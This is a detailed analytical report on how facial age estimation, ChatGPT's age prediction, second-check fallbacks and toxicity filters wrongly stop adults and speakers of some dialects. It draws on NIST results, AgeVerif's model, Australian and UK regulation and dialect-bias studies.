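The measure of adults stopped gives equal weight to each year of age from 18 to 71. A perfect estimator would stop everyone aged 18 to 24 and nobody older, which is 7 of the 54 ages, or 13%. An algorithm can score well below 13% only by overestimating the ages of many young adults, and it will probably do the same with minors. Viante.AI's algorithm stopped 3.6% of adults but let through 12.8% of minors on NIST's weighted measure, which emphasises 17-year-olds. An algorithm from the American company Regula stopped 12.6% of adults and let through 0.3% of minors.

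The equal weighting also makes the figure a poor forecast for most services. If a site's adult visitors were spread evenly across ages 18 to 34, a perfect estimator with a challenge age of 25 would stop 41% of them.

NIST's tables do contain the wrong-stop rates for the youngest adults, although they list them the other way round. Because the US drinking age is 21, one table counts people aged 18 to 20 as underage and gives the share who pass at a challenge age of 25. At a gate with a legal limit of 18 these people are adults, and everyone who doesn't pass is a wrong stop. The table averages over both sexes and six regions of birth:

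| Algorithm | 17-year-olds who pass | 18-year-olds wrongly stopped | 20-year-olds wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia (second entry) | 1.9% | 97% | 90% |
| Regula | 2.4% | 96% | 88% |
| Yoti (third entry) | 6.7% | 91% | 76% |
| Viante.AI | 37.3% | 55% | 31% |

The algorithms that best protect minors stop about nine in ten 20-year-olds. Most people of that age therefore have to take the second check, and an operator that calls it an exception is misdescribing its service to young adults.

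Better algorithms could reduce this burden by allowing a lower challenge age. To let through no more than 5% of 17-year-olds, an operator needs a challenge age of 23 with Regula's algorithm, 30 with the first algorithm from the Lithuanian company Neurotechnology, and 32 with the worst algorithm in the test.

Algorithms that let through similar shares of minors can wrongly stop very different shares of adults. On NIST's weighted measure, the second algorithm from the American company ROC lets through about 1.2% of minors at a challenge age of 25 and stops 8.8% of adults. Neurotechnology's second algorithm needs a challenge age of 28 to reach a similar figure for minors, 1.0%, and it then stops 26.3% of adults, about three times as many. Buyers should ask for comparisons at similar pass rates for minors, because comparing algorithms at the same challenge age mixes up accuracy with a tendency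 to estimate ages too high or too low.

Press reports tend to lead with other figures. Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* highlighted ROC's mean absolute error of 2.5 years for South Asian women, the lowest of any submission in February 2026. The invented example above has the same average error, and its gate still stops 83% of 22-year-olds.

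Biometric Update reported false negative rates, which in NIST's usage are the shares of adults stopped, for Onfido, an algorithm that Entrust submitted in 2026. The rates were 6.0% for women and 12.8% for men, among the lowest yet. The article gives neither the challenge age nor the ages of the people tested, so these figures can't be compared with those above. The lower rate for women could mean that the algorithm is more accurate for them, or that it gives them higher age estimates.

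### Differences by sex and region of birth

Most algorithms estimate girls to be older than boys of the same age. On application photographs, 30 of the 33 algorithms let through a larger share of girls than of boys aged 14 to 17 at a challenge age of 25. Women do not necessarily pass the age check more easily than men, because some algorithms that overestimate girls' ages underestimate those of older women.

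NIST groups people into six regions by country of birth, as a rough proxy for ethnicity. The table below shows the share of 30-year-olds whom each of two algorithms would stop at a challenge age of 25, calculated from NIST's acceptance rates on border photographs. The Portuguese company Youverse submitted one algorithm in July 2025, and Yoti submitted the other, its third entry, the same month.

| Region of birth | Youverse, women | Youverse, men | Yoti, women | Yoti, men |
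|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Africa | 17% | 1% | 9% | 4% |
| West Africa | 17% | 1% | 11% | 3% |
| East Asia | 58% | 26% | 2% | 1% |
| South-East Asia | 57% | 19% | 3% | 1% |
| South Asia | 29% | 5% | 10% | 3% |
| Eastern Europe | 21% | 7% | 3% | 1% |

Everyone in this table is 12 years over the legal limit. With Youverse's algorithm, more than half of the women born in East or South-East Asia would need a second check, compared with about 1% of men born in Africa. Application photographs are better and reduce the problem, but the algorithm would still stop 48% of 30-year-old women born in East Asia, compared with 7% of those born in Eastern Europe. It would also stop a quarter of 34-year-old women born in East Asia.

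By contrast, Yoti's algorithm stops women born in West Africa and South Asia most often, and its rate for women born in East Asia is one of the lowest among women. Which ethnic group age estimation disadvantages therefore depends on the algorithm. An operator has to test the one it uses, and test again when the supplier updates it.

Despite its lower rates, Yoti let through more girls aged 14 to 17 than Youverse did on border photographs, 20% compared with 14%. Among boys, Yoti let through 8% and Youverse 25%.

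Changing the challenge age would not fix Youverse's disparities. On border photographs, 83% of 17-year-old boys born in East Africa passed with the challenge age set at 25. The operator would have to raise it to stop those boys but lower it to admit the women born in East Asia. Setting a different challenge age for each group would require the gate to determine each visitor's ethnicity first, and few people would want an adult site to do that.

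An algorithm can also be biased in opposite directions at different ages. On average, Unissey's overestimates the age of 18-year-old women born in South Asia by 1.8 years and underestimates the age of 30-year-old women from the same region by 1.9 years. The first error helps minors of a similar age get in, while the second stops adults. For women born in Eastern Europe, the algorithm overestimates age by about 2.3 years on average at both ages. The gap between the two groups at age 30 is therefore 4.2 years, nearly three times the bias in the invented example.

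NIST doesn't establish what causes these differences. Its researchers avoid sorting faces by skin tone, which they consider hard to recover from a photograph and only one of many features a neural network could use. A plausible cause is that the models were trained on too few photographs of people from some groups, but most developers do not publish what they trained on.

### The same person, over and over

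Some individuals get age estimates that are too high or too low from almost every algorithm, which group averages do not show. NIST tested this with 1,991 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself every day since 2000. The first six algorithms nearly always overestimated his age, typically by about five years. The gap often persisted across the whole period, and NIST could not explain it.

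Kalina would have little trouble at an age gate, but someone whom the algorithms consistently read as five years too young would have a lot. With the spread from the earlier example, a 30-year-old like this would have a 50% chance of being stopped at a challenge age of 25, and the same thing would probably happen at the next site. A test that uses one photograph per person cannot detect this clustering of errors, which the previous section described.

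The estimates also vary from day to day. Depending on the algorithm, Kalina's estimated age changed by about one to three years on average between consecutive photographs. In a 60-second video of one of the NIST researchers, the estimates shifted when he talked, smiled or frowned, and tended to be higher when he wore thick-rimmed glasses. Someone close to the threshold might therefore pass on a second attempt, but a retry won't help a person whom the algorithm always estimates to be below it.

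### Photographs that are not selfies

None of NIST's four main image sets contains pictures like those typically taken at an age gate, where an adult holds a phone, perhaps in a dark room. The tests also leave out live sessions, in which the software can prompt a person to move closer or try again. The rate at which adults are wrongly stopped could be higher or lower in practice than in the tests, because poor lighting adds errors and helpful prompts remove some.

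Companies prefer the image sets that suit them. In Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance*, Yoti's chief executive, Robin Tombs, argues that mugshots are the closest to phone selfies. He cites his company's mean absolute error of 1.71 years on mugshots of white men aged 18 to 30. Mugshots may be close to selfies in resolution, but police take them with standard equipment and the subject facing the camera, which isn't true of all selfies. The figure also covers only one sex and one ethnic group, and it doesn't measure how many adults a gate would stop. Hanaoka and colleagues had declined to use the mugshots' race labels, which they called unreliable.

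The border photographs are probably a better guide to how an algorithm will perform on a careless selfie, and algorithms often do worse on them. Yoti's third algorithm let through 5.6% of girls aged 14 to 17 on application photographs and 19.7% on border photographs. Hanaoka and colleagues report that the people in the two sets have the same demographics, which suggests that picture quality explains much of the increase, although they did not analyse the causes in detail.

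The regional groups also have gaps. NIST excludes countries with high immigration from other continents, including the United States, the United Kingdom and France, because birthplace is a poor guide to ethnicity there. Someone born in London to Nigerian parents is in none of the six groups, nor is anyone born in Latin America or the Middle East. Operators in those places can use NIST's results to choose which algorithms to consider, but they need their own tests to find out which people the gate stops.

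### The model behind AgeVerif

Researchers can sometimes test a gate that is already in use without the operator's help. AgeVerif sends its age-estimation model to the visitor's browser, which allowed Bouchaud, of the research group AI Forensics, to examine it. The file matched an open-source model from 2019, whose developer had not trained it to tell minors from adults. Only about 7% of the faces in its training data belonged to minors, and about 6% belonged to Black people.

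AgeVerif had set an age threshold of 20 for France, 25 for Germany and the UK, and 23 elsewhere. A visitor whose age the model estimated at 24 would therefore get in from France but not from Germany. The UK setting didn't work because the software identified British visitors by the code "GB", while the threshold was stored under "UK". In a manual test from a British connection, the software applied 23 instead.

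Bouchaud ran the model on two public collections of faces with known ages or age ranges. On the first, UTK, a threshold of 20 blocked 9% of adults and let through 9% of minors. A threshold of 25 blocked 27% of adults and let through 4% of minors. At the French threshold, the model let through 27% of Black minors and 11% of white minors. At the German threshold, it let through 12% of Black minors and 4% of white minors.

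In the second collection, FairFace, the model wrongly blocked adults from some groups more often than others. At a threshold of 20, it would have blocked 34% of East Asian adults aged 20 to 29, 30% of South-East Asian adults and 18% of white adults. (The summary of Bouchaud's report refers to "South and East Asian" adults, but the figures are for East and South-East Asians.) The model also gave Black children less protection, since 14% of those aged 3 to 9 passed, compared with 6% of white children of that age.

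These results are strong evidence about the model but weaker evidence about AgeVerif as a whole. The developer had used UTK in training, so the model probably looks better on that dataset than it should. FairFace avoids that problem, but it labels people only by age range, and because one range is 10 to 19, Bouchaud couldn't use it to test teenagers near the legal limit, for whom the gate matters most. In real use, AgeVerif also combines several frames, which would reduce random errors but not a consistent bias. Bouchaud found similar disparities in AI-generated faces of minors at night, but this adds little evidence because a generated face has no true age.

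Wrongly blocking these adults may have done little to protect anyone. Bouchaud found that a visitor could skip the check by adding a cookie with a particular name to the browser. A teenager could learn this trick from a friend, while a young-looking adult who didn't use it would still have to prove their age another way.

### The Australian trial and the Guardian's reanalysis

Before Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s took effect in December 2025, the government commissioned the Age Assurance Technology Trial to test age checks on volunteers. The trial assessed products from dozens of companies, including facial age estimators, and did some of its testing with school pupils. Its 2025 report found no substantial disparity between demographic groups, but the Guardian reanalysed the data and concluded that the software was less accurate for Indigenous and south-east Asian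 people.

Both findings could be true. A trial that averages over many products can find little disparity even if each product is biased, because the products may favor different groups. The Youverse and Yoti results above show how this could happen. But a person uses one product at a time, and doesn't benefit if a different one would have treated them better.

"No substantial disparity" is also a weak finding when a group is small. Suppose a trial includes 50 adults from one group and a gate wrongly stops 10. The measured rate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 11% and 33%. A trial needs about 200 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference between rates of 20% and 10%. Testing the same 50 people on 20 products produces 1,000 results, but these are not equivalent to results from 1,000 people, because some of the 50 faces will look young to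 every algorithm.

The same arithmetic limits the Guardian's reanalysis, since a gap between small groups can arise by chance. Lower accuracy also doesn't show who gets stopped. If the software overestimates the ages of Indigenous adults, they will pass more easily, and the harm will fall on Indigenous children, who will get less protection. Determining whether the harm falls on adults or children requires knowing both the direction of the errors and the threshold.

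The Guardian's finding about south-east Asian people is more credible because Bouchaud's results and the Youverse figures also show high wrong-stop rates for this group, although Yoti's do not. Its finding about Indigenous Australians can't be checked in the same way because NIST's regions do not include Australia. The trial's data therefore can't support a general claim that the technology treats Indigenous people equally. The Guardian's analysis is a good reason to run a larger test with enough Indigenous volunteers to measure both kinds of error.

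### Age disputes in asylum cases

The UK Home Office announced in July 2025 that it would test facial age estimation on asylum seekers whose age is in dispute. Estimating a 17-year-old's age as 25 lets a child into an adult site, but in an asylum case the same error could lead officials to treat a child as an adult and deny them the care that children receive.

The people affected often come from regions where some algorithms do worst. NIST's East African group includes Sudan, Somalia and Ethiopia, and its South Asian group includes Afghanistan. On border photographs, Youverse's algorithm classified half of the 17-year-old boys born in South Asia and 83% of those born in East Africa as 25 or older. Other algorithms do much better, and nothing here indicates which one the Home Office would use. A test for this purpose should at least report how often the software classifies 16- and 17-year-olds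 as adults, separately for each of the main nationalities, because an overall average error could hide a high error rate for children from a country such as Sudan.

### Disability and facial difference

Evidence is scarcest for people with disabilities or facial differences, such as scars, facial paralysis or conditions that affect how a face grows. NIST's millions of photographs must include many such people, but the only personal details NIST mentions for the photographs are age and, in some sets, sex, country of birth or race. Without a record of disability, NIST cannot calculate an error rate for disabled people.

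Some medical conditions could cause errors because they change features that NIST lists among the things an algorithm must cope with, such as sagging skin, creases and the shape of the face. A condition that delays puberty could make an adult look years younger. Facial paralysis might also matter, since the estimates in NIST's video changed a lot with the researcher's expression. These are inferences, and the size of any effect is unknown.

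The closest thing NIST has measured is the effect of glasses. Four of the first six algorithms it tested made larger errors when people wore them, which suggests that less common differences in appearance are worth testing too.

A disability can also stop someone before the software estimates an age. AgeVerif tells users to turn their heads, which could exclude a person with limited neck movement, and a blind person may struggle to position their face in front of the camera. A face detector might fail to find an unusual face. NIST's low failure-to-process rates are weak evidence that people can manage these steps alone, because in most of its photo sets an officer or photographer was present to help position the subject.

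An overall error rate would not reveal these failures. If one adult in 1,000 has a condition that makes the gate stop them every time, this adds only 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate. To find such failures, testers need to recruit people with particular conditions and let them try the complete process, including the camera instructions. For very rare conditions, there may never be enough volunteers to calculate a reliable rate, but the operator can still record whether each person got through and provide a way to prove their age that doesn't depend on a face.

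## When an adult is taken for a minor: second checks and documents

The harm an age gate does to adults it mistakes for minors depends largely on how many of them complete the second check. ChatGPT is a useful case because OpenAI describes the process in some detail, and because it first estimates a person's age from how they use the service rather than from their face.

### How ChatGPT estimates a user's age

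OpenAI began predicting users' ages in January 2026. Its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the main signals as the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when it is active and usage patterns over time. A help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics the user discusses. The prediction can override the date of birth the user gave at sign-up. It can also change, so someone who has used the adult version for a year may be moved to the teen version.

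When the system can't estimate someone's age with confidence, or has too little information, OpenAI applies the teen safeguards. The burden of uncertainty therefore falls on adults the company knows little about, such as those with new accounts. A reader commenting on Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s* asked how many prompts the system needs before it can recognise an adult, which OpenAI has not said.

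TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* suggests that late-night use and questions about teenage topics may also get a user flagged. If so, the adults most at risk would include university students, night-shift workers and parents who help with homework. This is a guess, but OpenAI could test it by recruiting adults of known age from each group. It can't use people who have already proved their age to ChatGPT, because it promises not to run the prediction on their accounts.

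### What the teen version takes away

Since August 2026, OpenAI has given flagged users a separate version of ChatGPT, described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (OpenAI, 2026). This version reduces graphic violence, content that promotes unhealthy dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent role play. If a user seems to be taking a shortcut on an assignment, it can redirect them to Study Mode, which asks guiding questions instead of just giving the answer. OpenAI's head of youth and families told Engadget that the chatbot also shouldn't call itself a friend (quoted in Constantin, *ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026).

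Moving an adult to the teen version is a fallback, since the account stays active. An adult who mostly asks for recipes may lose nothing, and may even like having no ads. A crime novelist or a counsellor who treats eating disorders could lose the answers they pay for.

### From the flag to restored access

When a new prediction moves an adult into the teen version, OpenAI sends an email and shows a prompt in ChatGPT. The user can then verify their age in the account settings through Persona, an outside company. Depending on the country, Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government identity document or, as in Italy, both.

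If the check confirms that the user is an adult, OpenAI removes the teen restrictions and stops predicting that user's age. This is a strength of the design, because the classifier can't flag the same person again. If the check indicates that the person is under 18, the restrictions may stay.

In January OpenAI promised that wrongly placed users would "always have a fast, simple way" back. But the current help page says that the availability of verification varies by account. It says adults can verify at any time if an updated prediction has moved them out of the adult version, but others should check whether the option appears in their settings. An adult whom the system placed in the teen version from the start may therefore have no way to verify their age. The help page also says that a fault in the mobile apps shows the option to some people whose accounts can't use it.

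People can drop out at every step. The table shows an example with invented rates for 1,000 wrongly flagged adults from each of two groups. In this example, anyone whose selfie fails can try a document.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Notice the change | 900 | 900 |
| Start the check | 720 | 540 |
| Pass with a selfie | 684 | 324 |
| Fail the selfie but pass with a document | 32 | 151 |
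| Regain access | 716 | 475 |
| Never regain access | 284 | 525 |

An operator that counted only people who started the check would report success rates of 99% and 88%, but the rates among everyone flagged are 72% and 48%. In both groups, most of the people who did not pass never started the check. The operator also cannot tell from its records whether someone who ignored the email or refused the selfie is an adult or a teenager whom the classifier flagged correctly.

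### What is known about the error rate

OpenAI has released no error rates for its age prediction, either overall or by group. The only figure in circulation is from the Wall Street Journal, which reported that the system had at times taken about 12% of minors for adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. With about 100 million ChatGPT users under 18 each week, that would be about 12 million young people.

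The reported 12% is the share of minors the system misses, and the number of wrongly flagged adults can't be worked out from it. Suppose ChatGPT has 900 million adult users and 100 million minors. At a 12% miss rate, the system correctly flags 88 million minors. If it also flags 2% of adults, that adds 18 million people, and 17% of all flags are wrong. If it flags 10% of adults, that adds 90 million, and about half of all flags are wrong.

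TechRadar found adults, some of them paying subscribers, complaining that they were stuck in teen mode. Their complaints show that the error happens, but not how often or to whom.

### When the second check is a face scan

A selfie is a good remedy for many adults wrongly flagged as minors. If the system flags a 45-year-old because she keeps asking about school algebra, a face scan will probably clear her in seconds, since it relies on her appearance rather than her questions.

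A selfie check is much less useful to a 20-year-old than to an older adult. When people had to look at least 25 to pass, the strictest algorithms in NIST's tests stopped about nine in ten 20-year-olds. OpenAI doesn't publish the estimated age needed to pass its check, so outsiders can't tell how many young adults fail. Young adults are also likely to get many of the wrong flags, because a 19-year-old student uses a chatbot much as a 17-year-old does. They may therefore need the selfie check more often than other adults and also fail it more often.

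A second face scan is an even weaker remedy when the first check was also a face scan, because different algorithms often misjudge the ages of the same people. Switching services may not help either. Biometric Update lists Roblox, Substack and Reddit among the other companies that use Persona's age checks, so an adult whose age Persona's software misjudges could fail on all of them.

Allowing more attempts mainly helps people near the threshold, including minors. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, found that some social media platforms let users repeat an age check ten times or more, although good practice is no more than five. Its *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026) describes this as a way for children to get a false pass. If a 15-year-old had a 20% chance of passing each time and the attempts were independent, the chance of passing at least once would be 67% in five attempts and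 89% in ten. An adult whom the software consistently misreads needs a different kind of check.

### Who can show a document

Persona accepts passports, driving licences, national identity cards, residency permits and other documents, depending on the country. The document must be valid and show the holder's full name, date of birth and photograph. Users may cover the document's number.

The available figures on who has such documents are mostly American. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes laws that require age checks. EFF (2025) gives these figures for adults in the United States:

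- About 2.6 million citizens have no government photo ID of any kind.
- About 15 million citizens have no driving licence.
- Another 34.5 million adults have no licence or state ID card with their current name and address.

News reports sometimes confuse lacking a driving licence with lacking any identification. Gioino (2026), in *Social media companies are fighting the ‘age verification trap’*, writes that 15 million Americans lack any identification, but this appears to be the number without a driving licence.

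For ChatGPT, the first figure is the closest to the number of people a document check would shut out, because Persona accepts documents other than driving licences and OpenAI's list of requirements doesn't include a current address. It is still somewhat too low because it leaves out non-citizens, and undocumented immigrants often can't get a licence or state card. The second figure would be a better guide for a site that accepts only driving licences.

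Some groups are also more likely to lack documents. EFF reports that 18% of Black adults have no driving licence, and that disabled people and people on low incomes are less likely to have current identification. Some of these people belong to groups whose faces certain algorithms misread, so they could fail the selfie check and have no document to use instead.

Other people have a document but also have a good reason not to show it. EFF says 43% of transgender Americans lack documents with the correct name or gender. An old name doesn't necessarily make an age check fail, but the holder has to reveal it to a company they know nothing about. Someone hiding from an abusive partner may not want any record that connects their name to an account.

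It is also reasonable for users to distrust the company that checks their age. Gioino reports that a breach at 5CA, a contractor for the chat service Discord, exposed more than 70,000 government IDs. OpenAI states that Persona deletes selfies and documents within seven days of verification, and that OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age prediction. Short retention limits what a thief could steal, but users have to trust that the deletion happens. TechRadar quotes one user who would rather cancel the subscription and delete the account than send a selfie.

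A person who can't use a camera has fewer options. OpenAI suggests trying another device or, for those who can't take a selfie, using a government ID. But the user must still upload a picture of the ID, and the help page also describes Persona matching the ID photo to a selfie. A blind person may need someone else's help, and OpenAI doesn't describe a way to verify age without images.

### Australia's checks on under-16s

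Australia's social media ban requires platforms to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from having accounts. The false positives are people aged 16 or over who lose an account. Those aged 16 and 17 are probably the most at risk, because they are closest to the limit and many won't yet have a driving licence to prove their age.

Platforms told eSafety that they had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025, and over 310,000 more by early March. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has since stepped up its removals and put its own total at more than 750,000 by the end of June (Meta, 2026). *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported 1,536,000 in December.

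None of these counts separates correct removals from mistakes. They cover accounts the platforms judged to belong to children, so every false positive makes the total larger and more impressive. If 2% of Meta's removals were wrong, it removed about 31,000 accounts whose owners were entitled to keep them.

Meta looks for clues to a user's age in posts, comments, bios and captions, such as birthday celebrations and mentions of school grades. Such clues could easily lead the software to misclassify a teacher, or a mother who posts about her son's fifteenth birthday, as a minor. Meta has also strengthened its systems for stopping people from opening a new account after it removes their old one, so anyone it removes by mistake may be unable to start again.

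In one sentence of its March report, eSafety said it had received some submissions about users aged 16 or over losing access, but that this did not appear to be a widespread problem on any platform. This is the closest thing to an official finding on wrong restrictions, and eSafety gives no number. Its web form, which had drawn just over 760 submissions, asks the public how platforms are complying with the age limit. Someone who has lost an account would probably complain to the platform instead.

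eSafety may still be right, because the platforms were checking so few people. In tests reported in July 2026, the Australian company KJR Labs opened 50 accounts with a declared age of 16, and no platform asked for proof of age on any of them. Biometric Update's *Accuracy minimums for age checks could bring Big Social in line* explains that the platforms were relying on their own profiling of users' behaviour to decide whom to check. Of the ten platforms covered by the law, only the livestreaming service Kick refused to create an account without proof.

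Meta replied that the test appeared inconsistent with the regulator's guidance, which calls for formal checks when behaviour or a report suggests that a user is too young. The trade body for age-check companies argued that proper checks had "barely been tried". Its members would gain from stricter rules, but surveys of children support the point. CADE's *eSafety finds early decline in under-16 social media account ownership* reports that half of the under-16s who still had accounts said no platform had asked them to confirm their age. Another 18% said a platform had estimated their age wrongly. AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) describes a commercial survey in which only 31% of children had ever encountered a face scan.

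A low number of wrong restrictions in early 2026 is therefore weak evidence of what will happen once platforms check more people. Some platforms have already logged out every Australian user until they passed a third-party age check, so even adults who had done nothing to suggest they were children had to prove their age.

### Checks under the UK's Online Safety Act

Since July 2025, British law has required sites that allow pornography to use "highly effective" age checks to keep out under-18s. Besides face scans and identity documents, the regulator Ofcom accepts methods such as credit card checks, bank records and checks with a mobile phone network. A person without a passport may therefore be able to prove their age another way, if the site offers one.

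Ofcom does not seem to have published a count of the adults these checks turn away. Such a count would be hard to produce, because a visitor who closes the page when asked for a selfie might be a child, an adult without documents or an adult who objects to the request. A site could learn more by recording which methods people try and where they give up, and by surveying adults who left.

### Is a second check a small cost?

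Regulators argue that the burden on adults is small, at least compared with the harm to children. On its page *Social media age restrictions*, eSafety compares online age checks to those at a bottle shop, and the industry's objections to carmakers' resistance to seatbelts in the 1970s. The argument is strong for a typical adult. If a check takes five minutes and never has to be repeated, even a modest reduction in harm to children could justify it.

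EFF replies that the burden is unequal, and that uploading an ID differs from showing one in a shop, where nobody keeps a copy. It also argues that checks wrongly block adults from lawful speech while still letting some minors through. The two sides are mostly describing different people. If, for example, 95% of wrongly flagged adults spend five minutes on a check and the other 5% never get in, the regulator is right about the first group and EFF about the second. Averaging the two groups' experiences would misrepresent both.

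The regulators' case also depends on the gate protecting children, which isn't certain. eSafety's own evaluation found that three months after the Australian law took effect, most under-16s who had accounts beforehand had kept them or made new ones. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media testers posing as teenagers talked to ChatGPT about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder for up to an hour without triggering an alert to a parent. Fowler wants OpenAI to limit ChatGPT to adults until it fixes the teen version. An adult wrongly flagged as a minor would then lose the whole service, so the second check would matter far more.

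The penalties give platforms a reason to accept wrongly blocking adults. An Australian court can fine a company up to A$54.6 million for failing to take reasonable steps to keep children out. eSafety also tells platforms in its guidance to avoid practices that risk over-blocking, but the fine does not cover over-blocking.

### Comparing the alternatives

Every fallback shuts somebody out, but they don't all shut out the same people.

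| Fallback | What the user has to do | Who may be unable to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity document | Upload a picture of a valid document, often with a selfie | People without current ID, or who fear a leak |
| Card or bank check | Enter card details or approve a request to their bank | People without a suitable card or account |
| Vouching | Ask someone else to confirm their age | People with nobody suitable to ask |
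| Reusable age token | Prove their age once and store the result on a device | People who can't pass the first check, or who share a device |

A card check is quick and needs no camera. EFF notes that close to 20% of American households have no credit card, so a card check alone would exclude far more people than a document check alone. Offered alongside a document check, it helps anyone who has a card but no passport. Its main weakness is that a child can borrow a parent's card.

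Vouching takes the user little effort and could help someone with neither a document nor a card, but it is easy to abuse. eSafety found that some platforms demanded proof of parenthood, such as a lawyer's letter, from parents reporting that a child was under 16, but asked less of people vouching that a child was old enough. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* states that only the account holder can complete the check, so parents can't vouch for a ChatGPT user. For adults, a librarian or doctor might be a more reliable voucher than a relative, but the user would have to tell that person which service they wanted to use, unless the voucher confirmed only the user's age.

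A reusable proof-of-age token saves the most time. Someone who spends five minutes proving their age to each of ten services loses 50 minutes, but with a token they would lose five. AdNews' *Meta updates compliance with social media ban* (2026) describes one such token, AgeKeys, which stores a verified age signal on the user's device and shares it with participating platforms. Cryptographic methods called zero-knowledge proofs could also let a person prove that they are over 18 without revealing their date of birth.

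Meta wants phone makers or app stores to provide a single age signal for every app. In November 2026, it began using Apple's version in Australia. That version passes on an age range that a parent can set up on a teenager's phone. Meta has an obvious interest in moving the work to Apple and Google, but users would also benefit, because they would have to hand over their documents only once. However, one wrong age would then follow a person into every app. Meta suggests that apps could report suspected mistakes to the app store, which would correct them everywhere. Users would need to be able to do the same, so that a 19-year-old whose phone lists her as 15 doesn't have to appeal to each app separately.

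## Testing toxicity and content filters across dialects and identities

A date of birth shows whether an age gate made a mistake, but no comparable record shows whether a comment is toxic. Developers therefore pay people to label comments and train a filter to predict the labels. When the filter blocks a harmless comment, it may have predicted the label incorrectly, or it may have correctly predicted that a rater would wrongly label it toxic.

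### How harmless words come to predict toxicity

A text filter learns which words and phrases tend to appear in texts that raters labeled toxic. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, studied a filter that Jigsaw had trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. If the share of toxic comments in the training data was similar to the 9.6% in the test data, nearly 60% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 ÷ 0.005). With so few harmless uses to learn from, the filter treated the word as a sign of toxicity and gave "I am a gay man" a high score. This can happen even when raters label every comment correctly.

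Raters also make mistakes, particularly with speech they don't know well. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) used a word-based program to estimate which tweets in two labelled collections were in African American English, then trained a classifier on each collection. One classifier flagged as offensive 46.3% of the African American English tweets that raters had not labelled offensive, compared with 9.0% of such tweets in white-aligned English. Yet its accuracy was higher for African American English, at 94.3% against 87.5%. Accuracy that high with so large a share of inoffensive tweets flagged is possible only if raters had labelled the great majority of the African American English tweets offensive. A developer who checked accuracy alone would have missed the disparity in false positives and concluded that the classifier worked better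 for African American English.

Some of those labels were probably wrong. When Sap and colleagues told raters a tweet's likely dialect, the average score for whether an African American English tweet could offend anyone fell from 0.55 to 0.44, where 0 means "no" and 1 means "yes". If raters had labelled some harmless tweets offensive, the classifier's flags on those tweets were counted as correct, so the true false positive rate was higher than 46.3%.

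The classifiers in these two studies were small neural networks. Operators are now replacing such classifiers with large language models, which are better at reading a word in context. Many of the replacements are guard models, which screen what people send to a chatbot and what it answers. Some take their rules in plain language. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes Perspective as the de facto standard for measuring toxicity in research, so its closure removes a shared research measure as well as a filter.

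Newer models' errors can still vary with dialect. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) tested emotion classifiers, some of them based on GPT models, and found that the best performers wrongly detected anger and disgust more often in African American English than in general American English, and wrongly detected joy less often. Emotion detection differs from toxicity detection, but a model that wrongly labels a comment as angry may well label it as hostile too.

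### Real text, matched pairs and typos

The most direct test is to collect harmless posts that people in each group really wrote, run the filter on them and compare the false positive rates. Sap and colleagues did this with tweets, and Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, released a large set of real comments labeled with the identities they mention. If the sample resembles what the service's users write, this test gives the rates needed for the burden calculation. It can't show why the rates differ, because one group may swear more or discuss more violent topics. Testers also have to distinguish the people a comment mentions from its author, since anyone can write a comment about Muslims.

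A tester can isolate the effect of dialect or an identity term by changing only that part of a sentence and comparing the classifier's decisions on the matched pair. Dixon and colleagues inserted identity terms into templates such as "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything" to create 77,000 examples, half of them toxic.

When a tester runs harmless sentences through a filter in both a dialect version and a standard version, only the pairs that get different decisions contribute to the gap in false positive rates. Suppose that out of 1,000 pairs, the filter flags only the dialect version in 90 and only the standard version in 30. The dialect's false positive rate is then 6 percentage points higher, and a statistical test shows whether a split of 90 to 30 could easily arise by chance. But the size of the gap depends on which sentences the tester chose, so it doesn't predict how often the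 filter will stop a real user.

A filter may flag the dialect version of a perfectly matched pair because it associates the dialect with toxicity, or because it reacts badly to any unfamiliar text. The speaker loses access either way, but the developer needs to know which problem to fix. To find out, the tester can add random typos to the standard sentence until it differs from the original as much as the dialect version does, as measured by a text-similarity model. If the typos raise the flag rate as much as the dialect does, the problem is unfamiliar text in general.

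### Image filters in five English dialects

Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, tested the filters around image generators using matched pairs and a typo control. They started with 4,616 prompts in Standard American English, of which 2,400 were harmless photo captions and 2,216 asked for harmful pictures. GPT-5.4 rewrote each prompt in five other varieties of English.

The table shows the results for harmless prompts. NSFW-T is an open-source classifier that scores the prompt. PromptGuard adds a learned safety signal to the prompt that steers the image generator away from harmful content. It doesn't refuse anything, so the researchers counted it as over-censoring when the guarded picture was a much worse match for the request than the unguarded one.

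| Variety of English | NSFW-T: harmless prompts flagged | NSFW-T: gap after subtracting the typo effect | PromptGuard: harmless prompts over-censored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | n/a | 20.2% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | +28.3 points | 49.8% |
| African American | 32.4% | +16.8 points | 43.6% |
| Colloquial Singaporean | 21.3% | +5.3 points | 42.1% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 0.0 points | 39.7% |
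| Jamaican | 8.0% | −7.4 points | 47.2% |

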